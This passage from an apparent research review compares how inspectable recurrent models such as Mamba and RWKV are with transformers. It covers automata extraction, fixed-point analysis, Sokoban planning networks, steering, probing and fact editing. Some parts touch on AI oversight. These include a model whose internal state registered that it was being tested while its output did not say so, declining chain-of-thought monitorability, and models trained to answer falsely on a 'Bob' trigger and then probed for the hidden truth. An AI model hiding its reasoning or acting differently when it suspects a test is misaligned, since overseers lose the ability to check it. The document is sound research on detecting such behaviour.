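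Avoiding recurrence may not be enough to keep a model's reasoning readable. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Lindsey links this concern to growing capability.

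### The transformer's head start

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) lists studying a broader range of model families as an unsolved problem. Meanwhile, the tools for transformers keep improving. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026), Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues train one copy of a model to describe a residual-stream vector in words and another to rebuild the vector from that description. Before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, this method revealed cases in which the model's internal state represented the situation as a test but its output did not mention this.

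Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved lens that more reliably reveals the intermediate results a model uses in its reasoning. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, found that selected individual neurons in open-weight models steer behaviour about as well as trained methods do, though they usually detect harmful text less well than trained classifiers.

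These tools still fall well short of a full explanation. Lindsey writes that Anthropic's team used to aim mainly at fully understanding the mechanisms of neural networks, but now prioritises work that could help safety within about 6 to 18 months. Full understanding has proved difficult, while translating internal activity into text is going better. Anthropic already runs monitors based on such tools, but does not consider them reliable enough to be its main safeguard. Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced a similar turn away from ambitious reverse-engineering in December 2025, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

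Transformers' head start in tooling could mislead people who compare the two designs. If a tool that researchers have refined on transformers for years works less well on Mamba, the reason may be the tool rather than Mamba's design. Part of the head start should carry over to the residual stream of recurrent models, though not to their state. In the LessWrong post *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) accepts that the recent findings on neurons should transfer to other models at least in part, "perhaps until a fully recurrent architecture is the norm", but also asks whether they hold for nonsense text, jailbreaks and patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt. The same question applies to any tool for recurrent models.

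### Where the two sides part

Both sides can accept that transformers have a state, that Mamba's update can be rewritten as a kind of attention, and that the numbers in either state come without labels. They disagree about whether the four arguments' predictions will hold, for example that researchers can use decay times to predict what a model remembers and can edit one fact without disturbing others. They also disagree about the following questions, most of which experiments could settle.

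- Does a fact keep the same place in the recurrent state from one text to another, and as a text goes on? If it does, a single tool can find it. If it moves, a cache with one entry per token is easier to search.
- Do recurrent models learn simpler mechanisms than transformers trained on the same data, or the same mechanisms with different storage?

- Will the most capable recurrent models keep a linear update, or will they use loops and nonlinear feedback that allow long reasoning without words?
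- Does what works on small, purely recurrent networks still work on large hybrid models?

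## How far small recurrent networks have been reverse-engineered

The best evidence that explicit state makes models easier to inspect comes from recurrent networks far smaller than language models. Researchers have converted some of them into finite-state machines, explained others by finding the points where the state stops changing, and read plans out of a network that plays a puzzle game. But small networks and simple tasks also make inspection easier, so it is unclear how much the recurrence contributed to each success.

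### Extracting a finite-state machine

Am8ryllis wanted to train networks that are already equivalent to finite-state machines. *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2017) instead starts from ordinary recurrent networks that accept or reject strings of symbols, and searches for a small machine that gives the same answers. It uses L*, a 1987 algorithm that learns a machine through two kinds of query. A membership query checks whether the network accepts a particular string. An equivalence query looks for a string on which the network and a candidate machine disagree.

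Take a network trained to accept strings of 0s and 1s that contain an even number of 1s. It accepts the empty string and rejects 1, so the machine needs at least two states, Even and Odd. The network also accepts 0 and 11 and rejects 10, which fits a machine in which a 0 changes nothing and a 1 flips the state:

| State | After a 0 | After a 1 | Accept if the string ends here? |
|---|---|---|---|
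| Even | Even | Odd | Yes |
| Odd | Odd | Even | No |

L* reaches this table after a handful of membership queries, which only require running the network. Equivalence queries are harder because nobody can run the network on every possible string, so Weiss and colleagues use the network's state to answer them approximately. Their program divides the network's possible states into regions, in principle starting with a single region, and records which region each symbol leads to. In the parity example, the empty string and the string 1 both land in that region, although the machine assigns them to different states. The program then runs the network on both strings. The network accepts one and rejects the other, so the machine was right to separate them, and the program splits the region. If the network had accepted both, the program would have returned 1 as a counterexample and L* would have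 revised the machine. After the split, the transitions between regions match the table, and the extraction ends.

Weiss and colleagues' method recovered the correct machine in under two seconds for each of the seven Tomita grammars, a standard set of small languages. One grammar requires an even number of 0s and an even number of 1s, and its machine needs four states. They also trained networks on random ten-state languages, with up to 500 numbers in each layer's state. On average, the extracted machines agreed with these networks on at least 99.8% of test strings, even when the strings were 1,000 symbols long. For the same networks, an older method that split the range of every number in the state in half often produced machines with more than 60,000 states.

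Extraction can also expose mistakes that ordinary tests miss. One network, trained to recognise simple email addresses, classified all 40,000 training strings and all 2,000 test strings correctly. Within seconds, the extraction program found that the network accepted "25.net", which has no @ sign. However, the program never produced a useful machine for this network. Its last candidate had 134 states and did little better than chance on the training strings.

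Every counterexample is a real disagreement, but failing to find one doesn't prove that none exists. For example, a parity network's state might drift slightly with each symbol and cross into the wrong region only after 5,000 symbols. An exploration that stops once it has visited both regions would miss this error.

Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024) turned recurrent networks into Python code in *Opening the AI black box*. Their program converts the network's state into integers, builds a finite-state machine from them and then searches for a formula that reproduces the machine's transitions. It solved 32 of 62 algorithmic tasks.

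These methods use recurrence, because a program can merge all strings that leave the network in the same state into one state of a machine. In a transformer, strings of different lengths always produce different caches, so they can't be merged this way. Membership queries, however, work on any network that accepts or rejects strings. The clean results also depended on using languages with small machines that the researchers already knew, and nobody has such a machine for English.

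### Finding where the state stops changing

Many tasks involve quantities that vary continuously, which don't divide naturally into a few states. For these, Sussillo and Barak (2012), in *Opening the Black Box*, borrowed a method from the study of physical systems. If F(s) is the speed and direction in which the state s is changing, they define

q(s) = ½ |F(s)|²

which is zero only where the state stops changing. A computer starts from many states that the network visits during its task and adjusts each one to make q as small as possible. This leads to fixed points, and also to slow points, where the state still moves but very little. Close to such a point, a linear rule approximates the network's real rule well, and the eigenvalues of the linear rule show in which directions a small disturbance dies out and in which it grows.

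One of their examples has a state of just two numbers, which change at the rates

F₁ = (1 - s₁²) s₂

F₂ = s₁/2 - s₂

Both rates are zero at (1, ½), at (-1, -½) and at (0, 0). At the first two points both eigenvalues are -1, so the state returns after a small push. At (0, 0) they are about 0.37 and -1.37, so a disturbance grows in one direction and shrinks in another, which makes the point a saddle. A state that starts slightly to one side of it ends up at (1, ½), and a state on the other side ends up at (-1, -½). The system can therefore store one bit, and the saddle lies on the boundary between the two values.

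Sussillo and Barak found the same structure in a network of 1,000 units that they had trained to remember three bits. Each bit had an input that occasionally sent a pulse of +1 or -1, and the network had to keep reporting the sign of each input's latest pulse. The search found 26 fixed points, two of which had no obvious use. Eight of the 26 were stable, one for each combination of three bits, and saddles lay between them. As the researchers increased the strength of a pulse, the state passed closer and closer to a saddle and finally moved to the next memory.

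In a network of 200 units that produced waves at 51 different frequencies, the eigenvalues at the fixed points closely matched the frequency of each wave. As the mathematical argument predicts, a number computed from the linear rule described what the full network did. But Sussillo and Barak deliberately chose simple tasks, and the eight memories in a network that stores three bits can be predicted from the task alone. They left open whether the method would work on more complicated problems.

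In *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics* (2019), Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues trained four kinds of recurrent network to classify reviews from three collections as positive or negative, then searched for fixed and slow points. Plots of individual units looked like noise, but in their main example two or three directions accounted for about 90% of the variation in the state. The roughly 500 fixed and slow points lay close to a line. Words like "amazing" pushed the state towards one end, "horrible" pushed it towards the other, and neutral words hardly moved it. The state's final position along the line determined the classification.

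The eigenvalues explain why the network doesn't forget the start of a review. A component with eigenvalue λ fades with a time constant of

τ = 1 / |ln |λ||

tokens. Movement along the line had a time constant of about 1,000 tokens, which corresponds to an eigenvalue of 0.999, and the next slowest components had about 100. An average review in this collection was about 175 words long. After 175 steps, the slowest component keeps 84% of a word's effect, while one with a time constant of 100 keeps about 17%.

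These networks mostly count positive and negative words. That explanation is fairly complete, and a person can hold it in mind. But counting words is also close to the best strategy for the task. A simple classifier that ignores word order scored 93.4% on one collection of reviews, against 95.8% for the best recurrent network, and on another it beat all four networks. The linear approximation predicted the next state with an error of about 10%, but the errors accumulated over longer stretches, and a network that ran on the approximation alone classified reviews much worse.

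*How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis* (2020) examined a network trained on an artificial version of the task, in which "not" affected the next four words and "extremely" only the next one. It found the same line, plus separate state components that faded quickly after each modifier. According to *Interpretability of the Intent Detection Problem* (2026), classifiers with more categories follow a similar pattern, with three categories giving a triangle instead of a line.

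Fixed points of this kind exist because a recurrent network applies the same update at every step, but they don't transfer directly to Mamba. With constant coefficients and no further input, a Mamba layer's state decays towards zero, so a single layer can't have eight separate resting points. It could still keep a running count if its step size were near zero for neutral words. To find out whether it does this, researchers would have to study how the text sets the step size, which the fixed-point search doesn't reveal.

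### Plans in a network that plays Sokoban

In Sokoban, a player pushes boxes around a grid of walls until every box stands on a target. The player can't pull, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, trained a network of 1.29 million parameters on levels with four boxes, using only rewards, with no built-in search algorithm or examples of plans. The network applies its three recurrent layers three times before each move, so its recurrence runs both through depth and over time.

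The researchers trained a probe to read from the network's state the direction in which a box would next leave each square of the board. It could read at least 90% of box moves 50 steps before they happened. To test whether the network uses this information, the researchers edited the state so that the probe would output a different direction. The box then moved as intended in 49% of cases. Many of the failed edits would have trapped a box against a wall. When the researchers tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any worked, the figure rose to 82.5%. By their definition, the network therefore has a causal plan representation, because a simple model can read the future moves from the state and changing them there changes what the network does.

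The plan also improves with time. The network sometimes walks in circles at the start of a level, although every step reduces its reward. Its plans were worse than usual when it began to circle, and they then improved faster than at other times. When the researchers made it wait six steps before its first move, about 75% of the early circles disappeared.

As a control in the same study, Taufeeque and colleagues trained a network without recurrence, which works out everything from scratch at each move. A probe could read its plan almost as well, with an accuracy score of 84.5%, compared with 86.4% for the recurrent network. The comparison is inexact because the recurrent network was scored on harder levels, but it shows that a readable plan doesn't require recurrence. Recurrence made the plan persist from one move to the next and improve if the network waited.

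### How the network builds a plan

A probe can detect a plan but can't show how the network produced it, so Taufeeque and colleagues (2025) looked for the mechanism in this network's weights. The state consists of 96 channels, each a grid of numbers that follows the layout of the board. They found that 59 of these are path channels. In a "box right" channel, for example, a high value at a square means that a box on that square will be pushed right. Some path channels cover roughly the next ten moves and others cover later ones, so the plan can include pushing two boxes through the same square in different directions at different times.

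Erasing the state that the path channels carried over from earlier steps lowered the network's success rate by 58%, while doing the same to the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5%. Editing the box channels directly redirected the network slightly more often than editing along the probe's directions (86% against 82.5%), and the gap was much larger for channels that track the player (53% against 21%). The probes had put some of their weight on channels that merely correlate with the plan.

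The network extends its plan using small grids of weights called kernels, which compute a new value for each square from that square and its neighbours. In a corridor of six squares with a box on square 2 and the target on square 6, the solution is to push right from squares 2, 3, 4 and 5. Kernels that respond to the picture of the board first switch on the "box right" channel at square 2, next to the box, and at square 5, next to the target. A forward kernel then copies the value from square 2 to square 3, and a backward kernel copies the value from square 5 to square 4, which completes the plan. Other kernels let a path turn a corner, but they are weaker, so a path turns mainly when it can't go straight on.

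Walls produce negative values, which the kernels copy along a path just as they copy positive ones. A path that runs into a wall therefore weakens from its end back to the last junction, where the network can backtrack and take another route. Taufeeque and colleagues tested this explanation by forcing the values at one wall to be positive, and the network kept its path through the wall. In a larger test on 512 levels, the same change stopped a path from fading in 85% of cases for the long-term channels, but in only 49% for the short-term ones, where negative values also serve other purposes.

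When two routes compete, the stronger one suppresses the other. Researchers have disagreed about whether this amounts to search. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues concluded, with low confidence, that the network doesn't generate several plans and choose the one with the highest value. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, found signs that a network of the same type extends several plans at once, from both boxes and targets. The kernels fit that description, but the network doesn't seem to compare routes by length. When researchers filled in all but two squares of a 13-step route and a 7-step route, the network chose the longer one. It normally prefers short routes only because they connect sooner.

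Understanding the kernels also made it possible to fix a failure. The network failed on long zig-zag levels bigger than 15 by 15 squares because the values faded before a path was complete. Multiplying the weights that maintain the state by 1.2 let it solve such levels up to 25 by 25. Larger factors could make the values chaotic.

This is the optimists' most impressive result because it covers the plan, the process that builds it and some of the ways it fails. The researchers also found the same main parts in four other networks they had trained independently. But 21 channels still have no label, and the account doesn't explain what determines when the network switches from one box to another. Recurrence helped because the network reuses the same kernels at every step, so a few kernels explain a path of any length. Much of the clarity, though, came from the network's convolutional design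 and the familiar task. A convolutional network processes every square with the same weights, so its channels follow the board. Language models don't have a board that their state could follow. People also already knew what a Sokoban plan looks like, so they knew what to search for.

### When size carries the information

Most probes and steering methods assume that a network represents a feature as a direction in its activity. *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (Csordás, Manning and colleagues, 2024) describes small recurrent networks that violate this assumption. The task was to repeat, in order, up to nine random symbols drawn from a set of 30. The smallest networks represented each symbol by the same direction at every position and encoded the position in the vector's magnitude.

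A version with two symbols shows why this defeats a linear probe. Let A be the vector (1, 0) and B the vector (0, 1), and store the second symbol at a tenth of the size of the first:

| Sequence | Stored state | Second symbol |
|---|---|---|
| A A | (1.1, 0) | A |
| A B | (1, 0.1) | B |
| B A | (0.1, 1) | A |
| B B | (0, 1.1) | B |

From top to bottom, the first number in the state falls from 1.1 to 0 while the second symbol alternates between A and B, so no single cut-off separates A from B. The other number doesn't help, because the two numbers always add up to 1.1. The network can still recover the second symbol. For the sequence A B, it outputs the larger component, A, and subtracts it. Only 0.1 of B remains, so it outputs B next. Csordás and colleagues call this an onion representation because the network peels off one layer at a time.

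They tested the idea by trying to replace one symbol in the stored sequence, either by changing a direction reserved for its position or by adding a correctly scaled difference between the old and new symbols. The table shows how often the network then repeated the edited sequence correctly.

| Numbers in the state | Edit by direction | Edit by size |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 0% | 87% |
| 256 | 18% | 91% |
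| 512 | 91% | 95% |
| 1,024 | 100% | 94% |

With a state of 64 numbers, a more flexible, nonlinear probe that tried to read the whole sequence at once also failed. Someone who relied on standard probes would have concluded that the state didn't contain the sequence. The table also shows that an edit can succeed without matching the code the network uses, since editing by size works even on the largest networks, which keep a separate direction for each position.

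This result weakens the idea that a small state is easier to read, because the smallest states were the ones that used the awkward code. But Csordás and colleagues discovered the code by looking at the dynamics. The gates, which control how much of each new input enters the state, closed gradually as the sequence went on, which suggested that size might stand for position. They suspect that state-space models and transformers could learn similar codes, but did not test this. The code suits information that a network reads back in a fixed order, so it may be rare in language, where a model may need any earlier fact at any time.

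### From small networks to language models

Even tiny networks can resist a full explanation. In January 2026 the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that works on the theory of AI alignment, released a set of recurrent networks and transformers with between 8 and 1,408 parameters. ARC's *AlgZoo* includes a recurrent network that reads a list of numbers and reports the position of the second largest. The update is as explicit as it could be:

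s_(t+1) = ReLU(W s_t + U x_t)

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The largest network that ARC believes it more or less fully understands has 32 parameters. It tried and failed to fully understand one with 432.

The fairly detailed account of a Sokoban network with 1.29 million parameters meets a looser standard than ARC's. ARC wants to explain why a network is as accurate as it is, which requires accounting for every weight that matters. Taufeeque and colleagues wanted to know how the Sokoban network plans, and could leave a fifth of its channels unlabelled. The looser standard is probably enough for most safety purposes, because an auditor who wants to know what an AI agent will do next needs the plan more than a complete theory of the weights. But if 432 parameters with a known update rule are too many for a full explanation, explicit state alone does not make one feasible.

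Researchers have explained small transformers thoroughly too. The 2025 Sokoban study lists examples, including transformers that do modular addition and one that finds paths through small binary trees. It describes existing explanations of large language models such as Claude 3.5 Haiku as local, meaning they hold for particular prompts, whereas an explanation based on weights applies to any input. This suggests that size matters more than recurrence, although studies of different tasks can't separate their effects.

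It would take fairly little work to begin separating the effect of recurrence from the effects of the game and the convolutional layout. Researchers could analyse the weights of the non-recurrent Sokoban network in the same detail as those of the recurrent one. If they found an equally clear mechanism, the game and the convolutional layout would explain most of the clarity.

Testing whether recurrent models are easier to inspect than transformers would require a language model of each kind, of the same size and trained on the same text. A suitable task would be tracking who holds which object through a story thousands of tokens long. Two teams, given equal time, would each try to explain how their model does this. They would then predict, for new stories, what the model stores after each sentence, where it will make mistakes and what will happen if they change one owner. If the recurrent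 model's team predicted clearly better, and the gap held or widened as the models grew, that would be strong evidence that recurrent models are easier to inspect. If the teams did equally well, the successes with small recurrent networks would mostly be due to the small size and simplicity of those networks and their tasks.

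## Transformer tools tried on Mamba and other recurrent language models

Researchers have mostly tested whether tools built for transformers still work on recurrent language models. The tools work about as well on Mamba's residual stream as on that of a similarly sized transformer, but tracing information from one token to another takes more effort in Mamba. These experiments used models with at most 7 billion parameters, far fewer than leading models have, so the results may not hold for the large hybrids now in use.

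### Steering

Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2025) provide the closest comparison of steering in *Do Transformer Interpretability Methods Transfer to RNNs?*, the final version of their 2024 preprint. They compared Mamba 2.8B with BTLM 3B, a transformer trained on the same text collection, and trained both further on the same chat data. They tested both with two-choice questions about seven behaviours. One question asks whether the model consents to a change that would make it use more slang, and a "yes" counts as corrigibility, or willingness to accept correction.

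The steering vector for each behaviour came from the residual stream at the answer letter and was added back, usually at up to three times its natural strength in either direction. At the best layer, the largest change in the probability of a behaviour was 0.15 in Mamba (for survival instinct) and 0.2 in BTLM (for hallucination). Steering had a somewhat smaller effect on Mamba than on BTLM for many of the behaviours, and sycophancy barely changed in either model.

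Under the compression argument, the recurrent model should respond more strongly, but this result weakly suggests the opposite. The gap is small, and the two models showed their largest responses on different behaviours. A multiplier of 3 also isn't the same steering strength in both models, because the vectors kept their natural length. The result shows no clear advantage for either design.

Another comparison used two 7-billion-parameter models, RWKV-v5 and the transformer Llama 2. RWKV again responded less to the pushes for some behaviours, but it responded more predictably, whereas in Llama 2 a stronger push sometimes had a weaker effect. The compression argument allows for more consistent responses in a recurrent model, but these two models were trained on different data, so recurrence may not be the reason.

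Paulo and colleagues then tried the state steering they had proposed. It worked in both Mamba and RWKV, and combining it with ordinary steering usually helped slightly. The combined effect was smaller than the sum of the two separate effects, probably because changing the residual stream already changes what the layers write into their states. For survival instinct in Mamba, the combination did slightly worse than ordinary steering alone.

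State steering also worked with a single edit. The researchers took RWKV's state for the instruction "Use French", subtracted its state for "Write in English", and added half of the difference just before the model answered a request for a story about dogs. The model wrote the story in French. A similar vector for hate minus love produced a story about sullen dogs with charred fur. So one change to the state can affect a whole story, as expected from the compression argument. But these are selected examples, and there is no comparison with a transformer that received a single edit. Such an edit might also last in a transformer, since the cache would store keys and values computed from the edited vector.

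Later steering results don't settle the question. Wang and Reid succeeded more often on Mamba-1 (96%) and Mamba-2 (99%) than on the transformer Pythia (75%), but they edited both the residual stream and the state in the Mamba models and only the residual stream in Pythia. *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks* (2026) tests steering on six benchmarks, but it lists only Mamba and related models, with no matched transformer.

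### Lenses and probes

A tuned lens is a logit lens with a small trained correction for each layer. Paulo and colleagues trained tuned lenses for three sizes of Mamba and for an earlier RWKV model. As in transformers, the tuned lens's predictions improved steadily with depth and beat the plain logit lens at every layer. The plain lens did much worse on Mamba's early layers than on RWKV's because of how these Mamba models handle tokens, not because of recurrence. They use the same matrix to turn tokens into vectors and vectors back into tokens, so the plain lens on an early layer mostly returns the token the model has just read.

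The probing experiment is more relevant to safety. For each of eleven tasks, the researchers trained a version of Mamba and a version of BTLM to give systematically false answers when the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt and correct ones when "Alice" did. They then trained probes on easy questions with Alice and tested them on hard questions with Bob, to see whether a probe could recover the correct answer while the model gave a false one. They also used the probes' outputs to build an anomaly detector that had to distinguish Bob's hard questions from Alice's. In the table, 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A contrast pair is one question with each of its two possible answers.

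| Type of probe | Correct answer, Mamba | Correct answer, BTLM | Anomaly, Mamba | Anomaly, BTLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.76 | 0.69 | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| Difference of averages | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| Linear discriminant | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| Logistic regression on contrast pairs | 0.76 | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.81 |
| Contrast-consistent search (no labels) | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
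| Contrastive clustering (no labels) | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.76 | 0.81 |

The probes did better on Mamba in every row, and the anomaly detector did worse. Most of the gaps are small, and all of them come from one pair of models, so they could be due to those particular models rather than their architectures. The probes also read only the residual stream, so their results don't show whether the state is readable.

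### Locating and editing facts

Researchers have also looked for facts that a model learned in training, such as which sport Michael Jordan played. These facts are in the weights, not in the recurrent state, which starts empty for each new text. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (Sen Sharma, Atkinson and Bau, 2024) compared Mamba-2.8B with Pythia-2.8B, which was trained on the same text.

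They patched pieces of Mamba's activity from a run on "Michael Jordan professionally played" into a run on the same prompt about Pelé. The score for each piece was

indirect effect = (p_patched - p_Pelé) / (p_Jordan - p_Pelé)

where each p is the probability of "basketball" in that run. If it is 0.8 in the Jordan run, 0.1 in the Pelé run and 0.45 after patching, the effect is 0.35 / 0.7 = 0.5, so the copied piece restores half of the answer.

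Across 400 facts, patching Mamba's residual stream had a strong effect in the early and middle layers at the last token of the name, and in the late layers at the last token of the prompt. Earlier researchers had found the same two places in GPT models. Patching the output of Mamba's state-space part had a strong effect only at the last token of the prompt, in the late layers, much as patching attention does in a transformer.

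The roles of Mamba's components were harder to distinguish than those of Pythia's. In Pythia, the MLPs affect the answer at the name but not at the end of the prompt, which suggests that they retrieve the fact. No component of Mamba specialises in this way. However, Mamba's layers have more clearly separate roles than Pythia's, and the fact moves from the name to the end of the prompt at around layer 46.

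Sen Sharma and colleagues also edited facts with a method called ROME, which changes one weight matrix just enough to give one input a new output. For example, an edit might make the model name Emmanuel Macron as president of England. After a good edit, the model still gives the new answer when the prompt is reworded, and it still names Joe Biden as president of the United States. In tests on 2,000 facts, edits to Mamba worked well over a range of early and middle layers, as they do in Pythia. The best matrix to edit was the one that writes a layer's output to the residual stream. Edits to the gate's matrix suddenly failed in some middle layers, though the patching results could have suggested editing there.

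They also tested whether a simple linear formula, fitted to five examples, could replace the model's own method of extracting a fact. The formula was right for more than half of the facts in 10 of 26 relation types in Mamba and 11 of 26 in Pythia.

Attention knockout was the only tool that did not transfer easily. In a transformer, a researcher can cut the path between two tokens by setting one attention weight to zero. Mamba's convolution mixes neighbouring tokens, and the result passes through a nonlinear function before it reaches the state, so Sen Sharma and colleagues could not cleanly remove one token's influence on another. They instead blocked a token's influence on all later tokens, which is a cruder test.

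Endy, Grosbard and colleagues (2025) used a more precise method in *Mamba Knockout for Unraveling Factual Information Flow*. They rewrote the Mamba layer as attention, as Ali and colleagues had done, and set single entries in the resulting table to zero. They tested 672 facts that every model in the comparison knew. Cutting the path from the subject to the last token in the middle-to-late layers made the right answer less likely in Mamba-1, Mamba-2 and GPT-2. Other paths differed between the models, with GPT-2 relying on the words for the relation ("is owned by") in its earliest layers and the Mamba models only in later ones.

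When Endy and colleagues used knockout to cut the last token's path to itself in Mamba-1's final nine layers, the probability of the right answer rose to nearly 1, however low it had been before. They have not explained this, so it is unclear whether the knockout only removes information or also disturbs the model in some other way.

Endy and colleagues also tried a test that depends on Mamba's explicit dynamics. They sorted each layer's channels by the decay rates in the weights, then blocked either the slowest-fading third or the fastest-fading third between the subject and the last token. Blocking the slow third did about as much damage as blocking every channel, while blocking the fast third did almost none. This supports the mathematical argument, because the researchers could tell from the weights which channels carried the fact. The success is modest, though, because a channel that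 forgets quickly could hardly carry a name across several words, and knowing which channels carry a fact doesn't reveal how they encode it.

### Whether the two designs learn the same features

If transformers and Mamba learn the same features, much of what researchers know about transformers should also apply to Mamba. In *Towards Universality*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024) trained sparse autoencoders on the residual streams of Pythia-160M and Mamba-130M, with 24,576 features per layer. Both models were trained on the same text and use the same tokenizer. For each Pythia feature, the researchers looked for the Mamba feature whose activations correlated most closely with it over a million tokens.

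The average correlation between a Pythia feature and its best match in Mamba was 0.74, where 1 would be a perfect match. Two controls show how high it could have been. Matching Pythia against a second Pythia with a different random start gave 0.76, and matching two autoencoders trained on the same Pythia gave 0.81. Changing the architecture therefore lowered the correlation by only 0.02 more than retraining the same architecture did. Matching features also appeared at similar relative depths, so a feature in layer 4 of Pythia's 12 usually had its match around layer 8 of Mamba's 24. Individual neurons, however, showed almost no similarity between the two models.

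Features that respond to a single word or punctuation mark matched almost perfectly between the two designs, while most features for more complex themes scored between 0.3 and 0.8. Two Pythia models compared with each other showed the same trend, so complex features are hard to match even within one design. An autoencoder finds only some of a model's features, and the two designs could differ more in those it misses.

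*Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers* (Nagaraj, Oruganti and colleagues, September 2026) reports even closer agreement, but on weaker evidence. It compares one middle layer of Mamba-130M with one of Pythia-70M over 10 million tokens of Wikipedia, and classes 99.98% of Mamba's features as aligned with a Pythia feature. Two features count as aligned if their overlap is above 0.35. Overlap is the number of tokens on which both features are active divided by the number on which at least one is.

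However, no pair scored above 0.41. If two features are each active on 1,000 tokens, a score of 0.41 means both are active on about 580 tokens and only one is active on about 840 others. The researchers chose the 0.35 cut-off after seeing the scores, and they did not measure how much random pairs overlap. Two unrelated features that were each active on half of all tokens would score about 0.33 by chance, while rarely active ones would score close to zero.

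The autoencoders also differed in size, with 32,768 features for Pythia and 12,288 for Mamba. Pythia's larger set makes each Mamba feature more likely to have a match. Mamba's smaller set may force unrelated things into one feature, which makes the few mismatches hard to interpret. One Mamba feature responded to times in tables, slashes in web addresses, the hyphen in "K-12" and capital letters in Spanish words. Its closest match in Pythia responded only to line breaks after times in tables. Nagaraj and colleagues suggest that Mamba's fixed-size state causes such mixing, but they acknowledge that the smaller autoencoder could cause it too. The earlier study is more reliable because it used autoencoders of equal size and proper controls.

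### How Mamba remembers a pair

Models with similar features can still use them in different ways. One well-studied mechanism in transformers, called induction, continues a repeated sequence. For example, if a text has mentioned "Anna Berg" and "Anna" appears again, induction predicts "Berg". One attention head adds information about "Anna" at the position of "Berg". A later head, at the second "Anna", finds that position and copies "Berg".

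Wang and colleagues traced the same behaviour in Mamba-130M mainly to the state in layer 17. The layer's convolution combines "Anna" and "Berg" before they reach the state, and writes them one token late, when the model reads the word after "Berg". The researchers don't know why. *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification Circuit in Mamba* reports a similar delay in a task where the model must work out which of two people receives something. There, the convolution in layer 39 shifts the names one position forward.

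Arora, Rathi and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Evaluation of Transformers and State Space Models*, tested how much Mamba depends on the convolution. They trained small models from scratch on lists of keys and values, such as

A 2 C 3 F 9 D 1 C

where the right continuation is 3, the value that followed C before. With 32 pairs in the list, the best transformers gave the right answer a probability of 100%, and the best Mamba gave it 90%. The researchers then changed the key in the list, which made the models fail, and restored the original activity in one place at a time to see where the answer came back.

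In Mamba, the convolution joins the key to its value, and the state-space part retrieves the value later. In nine of the ten Mamba models that learned the task, the convolution carried the key to the position of the next key, F in this example. Its window there covers 2, C, 3 and F. Mamba uses this window to compute both what to write (x_t) and where to write it (B_t), so on reading F it can store 3 under C. Mamba failed almost completely when the convolution was removed or its window was cut to one token.

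Someone who looked only at the state could draw wrong conclusions from this. The link between C and 3 would first appear when the model reads F, so F would seem to have caused it. A probe that read the state right after the 3 might miss the pair, although the information would still be in the convolution's window. If a researcher swapped only the state between two runs at that moment, the old window would remain, and the model would write the old pair into the new state. The change here comes mostly from the two tokens before the current one, whereas watching the state one token at a time assumes that each change comes from the current token. Recording the convolution's window as well avoids these mistakes.

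Mamba doesn't always need the convolution. Arora and colleagues also used a task in which the key and value can be any distance apart, such as reading "John had chicken and Mary had pork" and then answering who ate the chicken. Without convolutions, the best Mamba still scored 93%, and it solved the task in two steps, as a transformer does. So where Mamba forms a memory can depend on the task and on which components it has.

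### Tracing influence without an attention map

A transformer computes tables of attention weights as it runs, so researchers need little extra work to get a first estimate of which earlier tokens influenced a word. For Mamba, they have to calculate the equivalent tables separately, and there are far too many to read one by one. LaTIM (Pitorro and Treviso, 2025) combines these tables into one score for each pair of tokens.

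The main obstacle is again the convolution. Its output passes through the SiLU function, which multiplies a number x by 1 / (1 + e^(-x)). Suppose two tokens each contribute 1 to the convolution's output. SiLU turns their total of 2 into 1.76, but it turns each 1 taken separately into 0.73, for a sum of only 1.46. The remaining 0.30 comes from combining the tokens, so it can't be attributed to either one alone.

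Pitorro and Treviso offer two ways around this. The first is to apply SiLU to each token's part separately and accept the error, which in a 370-million-parameter Mamba-2 grew from 0.21 in the first third of the layers to 0.57 in the last third. The second is to remove SiLU and train the model further, which makes the division exact. Translation quality hardly changed (83.3 against 83.4 on a standard score).

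LaTIM improves on the averaged tables of Ali and colleagues. When a Mamba-2 model copied a string of 50 tokens, LaTIM found 74% of the expected links between originals and copies, compared with 39% for the older method. On German-English translations that people had aligned word by word, LaTIM's error rate was between 0.44 and 0.52, compared with about 0.85. These tests assume that the model uses the tokens a person would expect, which is plausible for copying but less certain for translation.

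*MambaLRP* (Rezaei Jafari, Montavon and colleagues, 2024) presents a method that divides the score of the model's answer among the components of each earlier layer, back to the input tokens. The shares should add up to the same total at every layer. A simple way to compute them is to multiply each input by its gradient, the rate at which the output changes with that input. In Mamba, this doesn't preserve the total through the SiLU function, the state-space part and the gate.

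The gate multiplies two quantities that both depend on the token. If both equal x, the output is x². At x = 3, the output is 9 and the gradient is 6. The token's share is the gradient times x, which is 18, or twice the output. MambaLRP treats half of the product as a constant, which halves the gradient and brings the share back to 9. For the state-space part, it holds the coefficients A_t, B_t and C_t fixed at the values they had on the input text.

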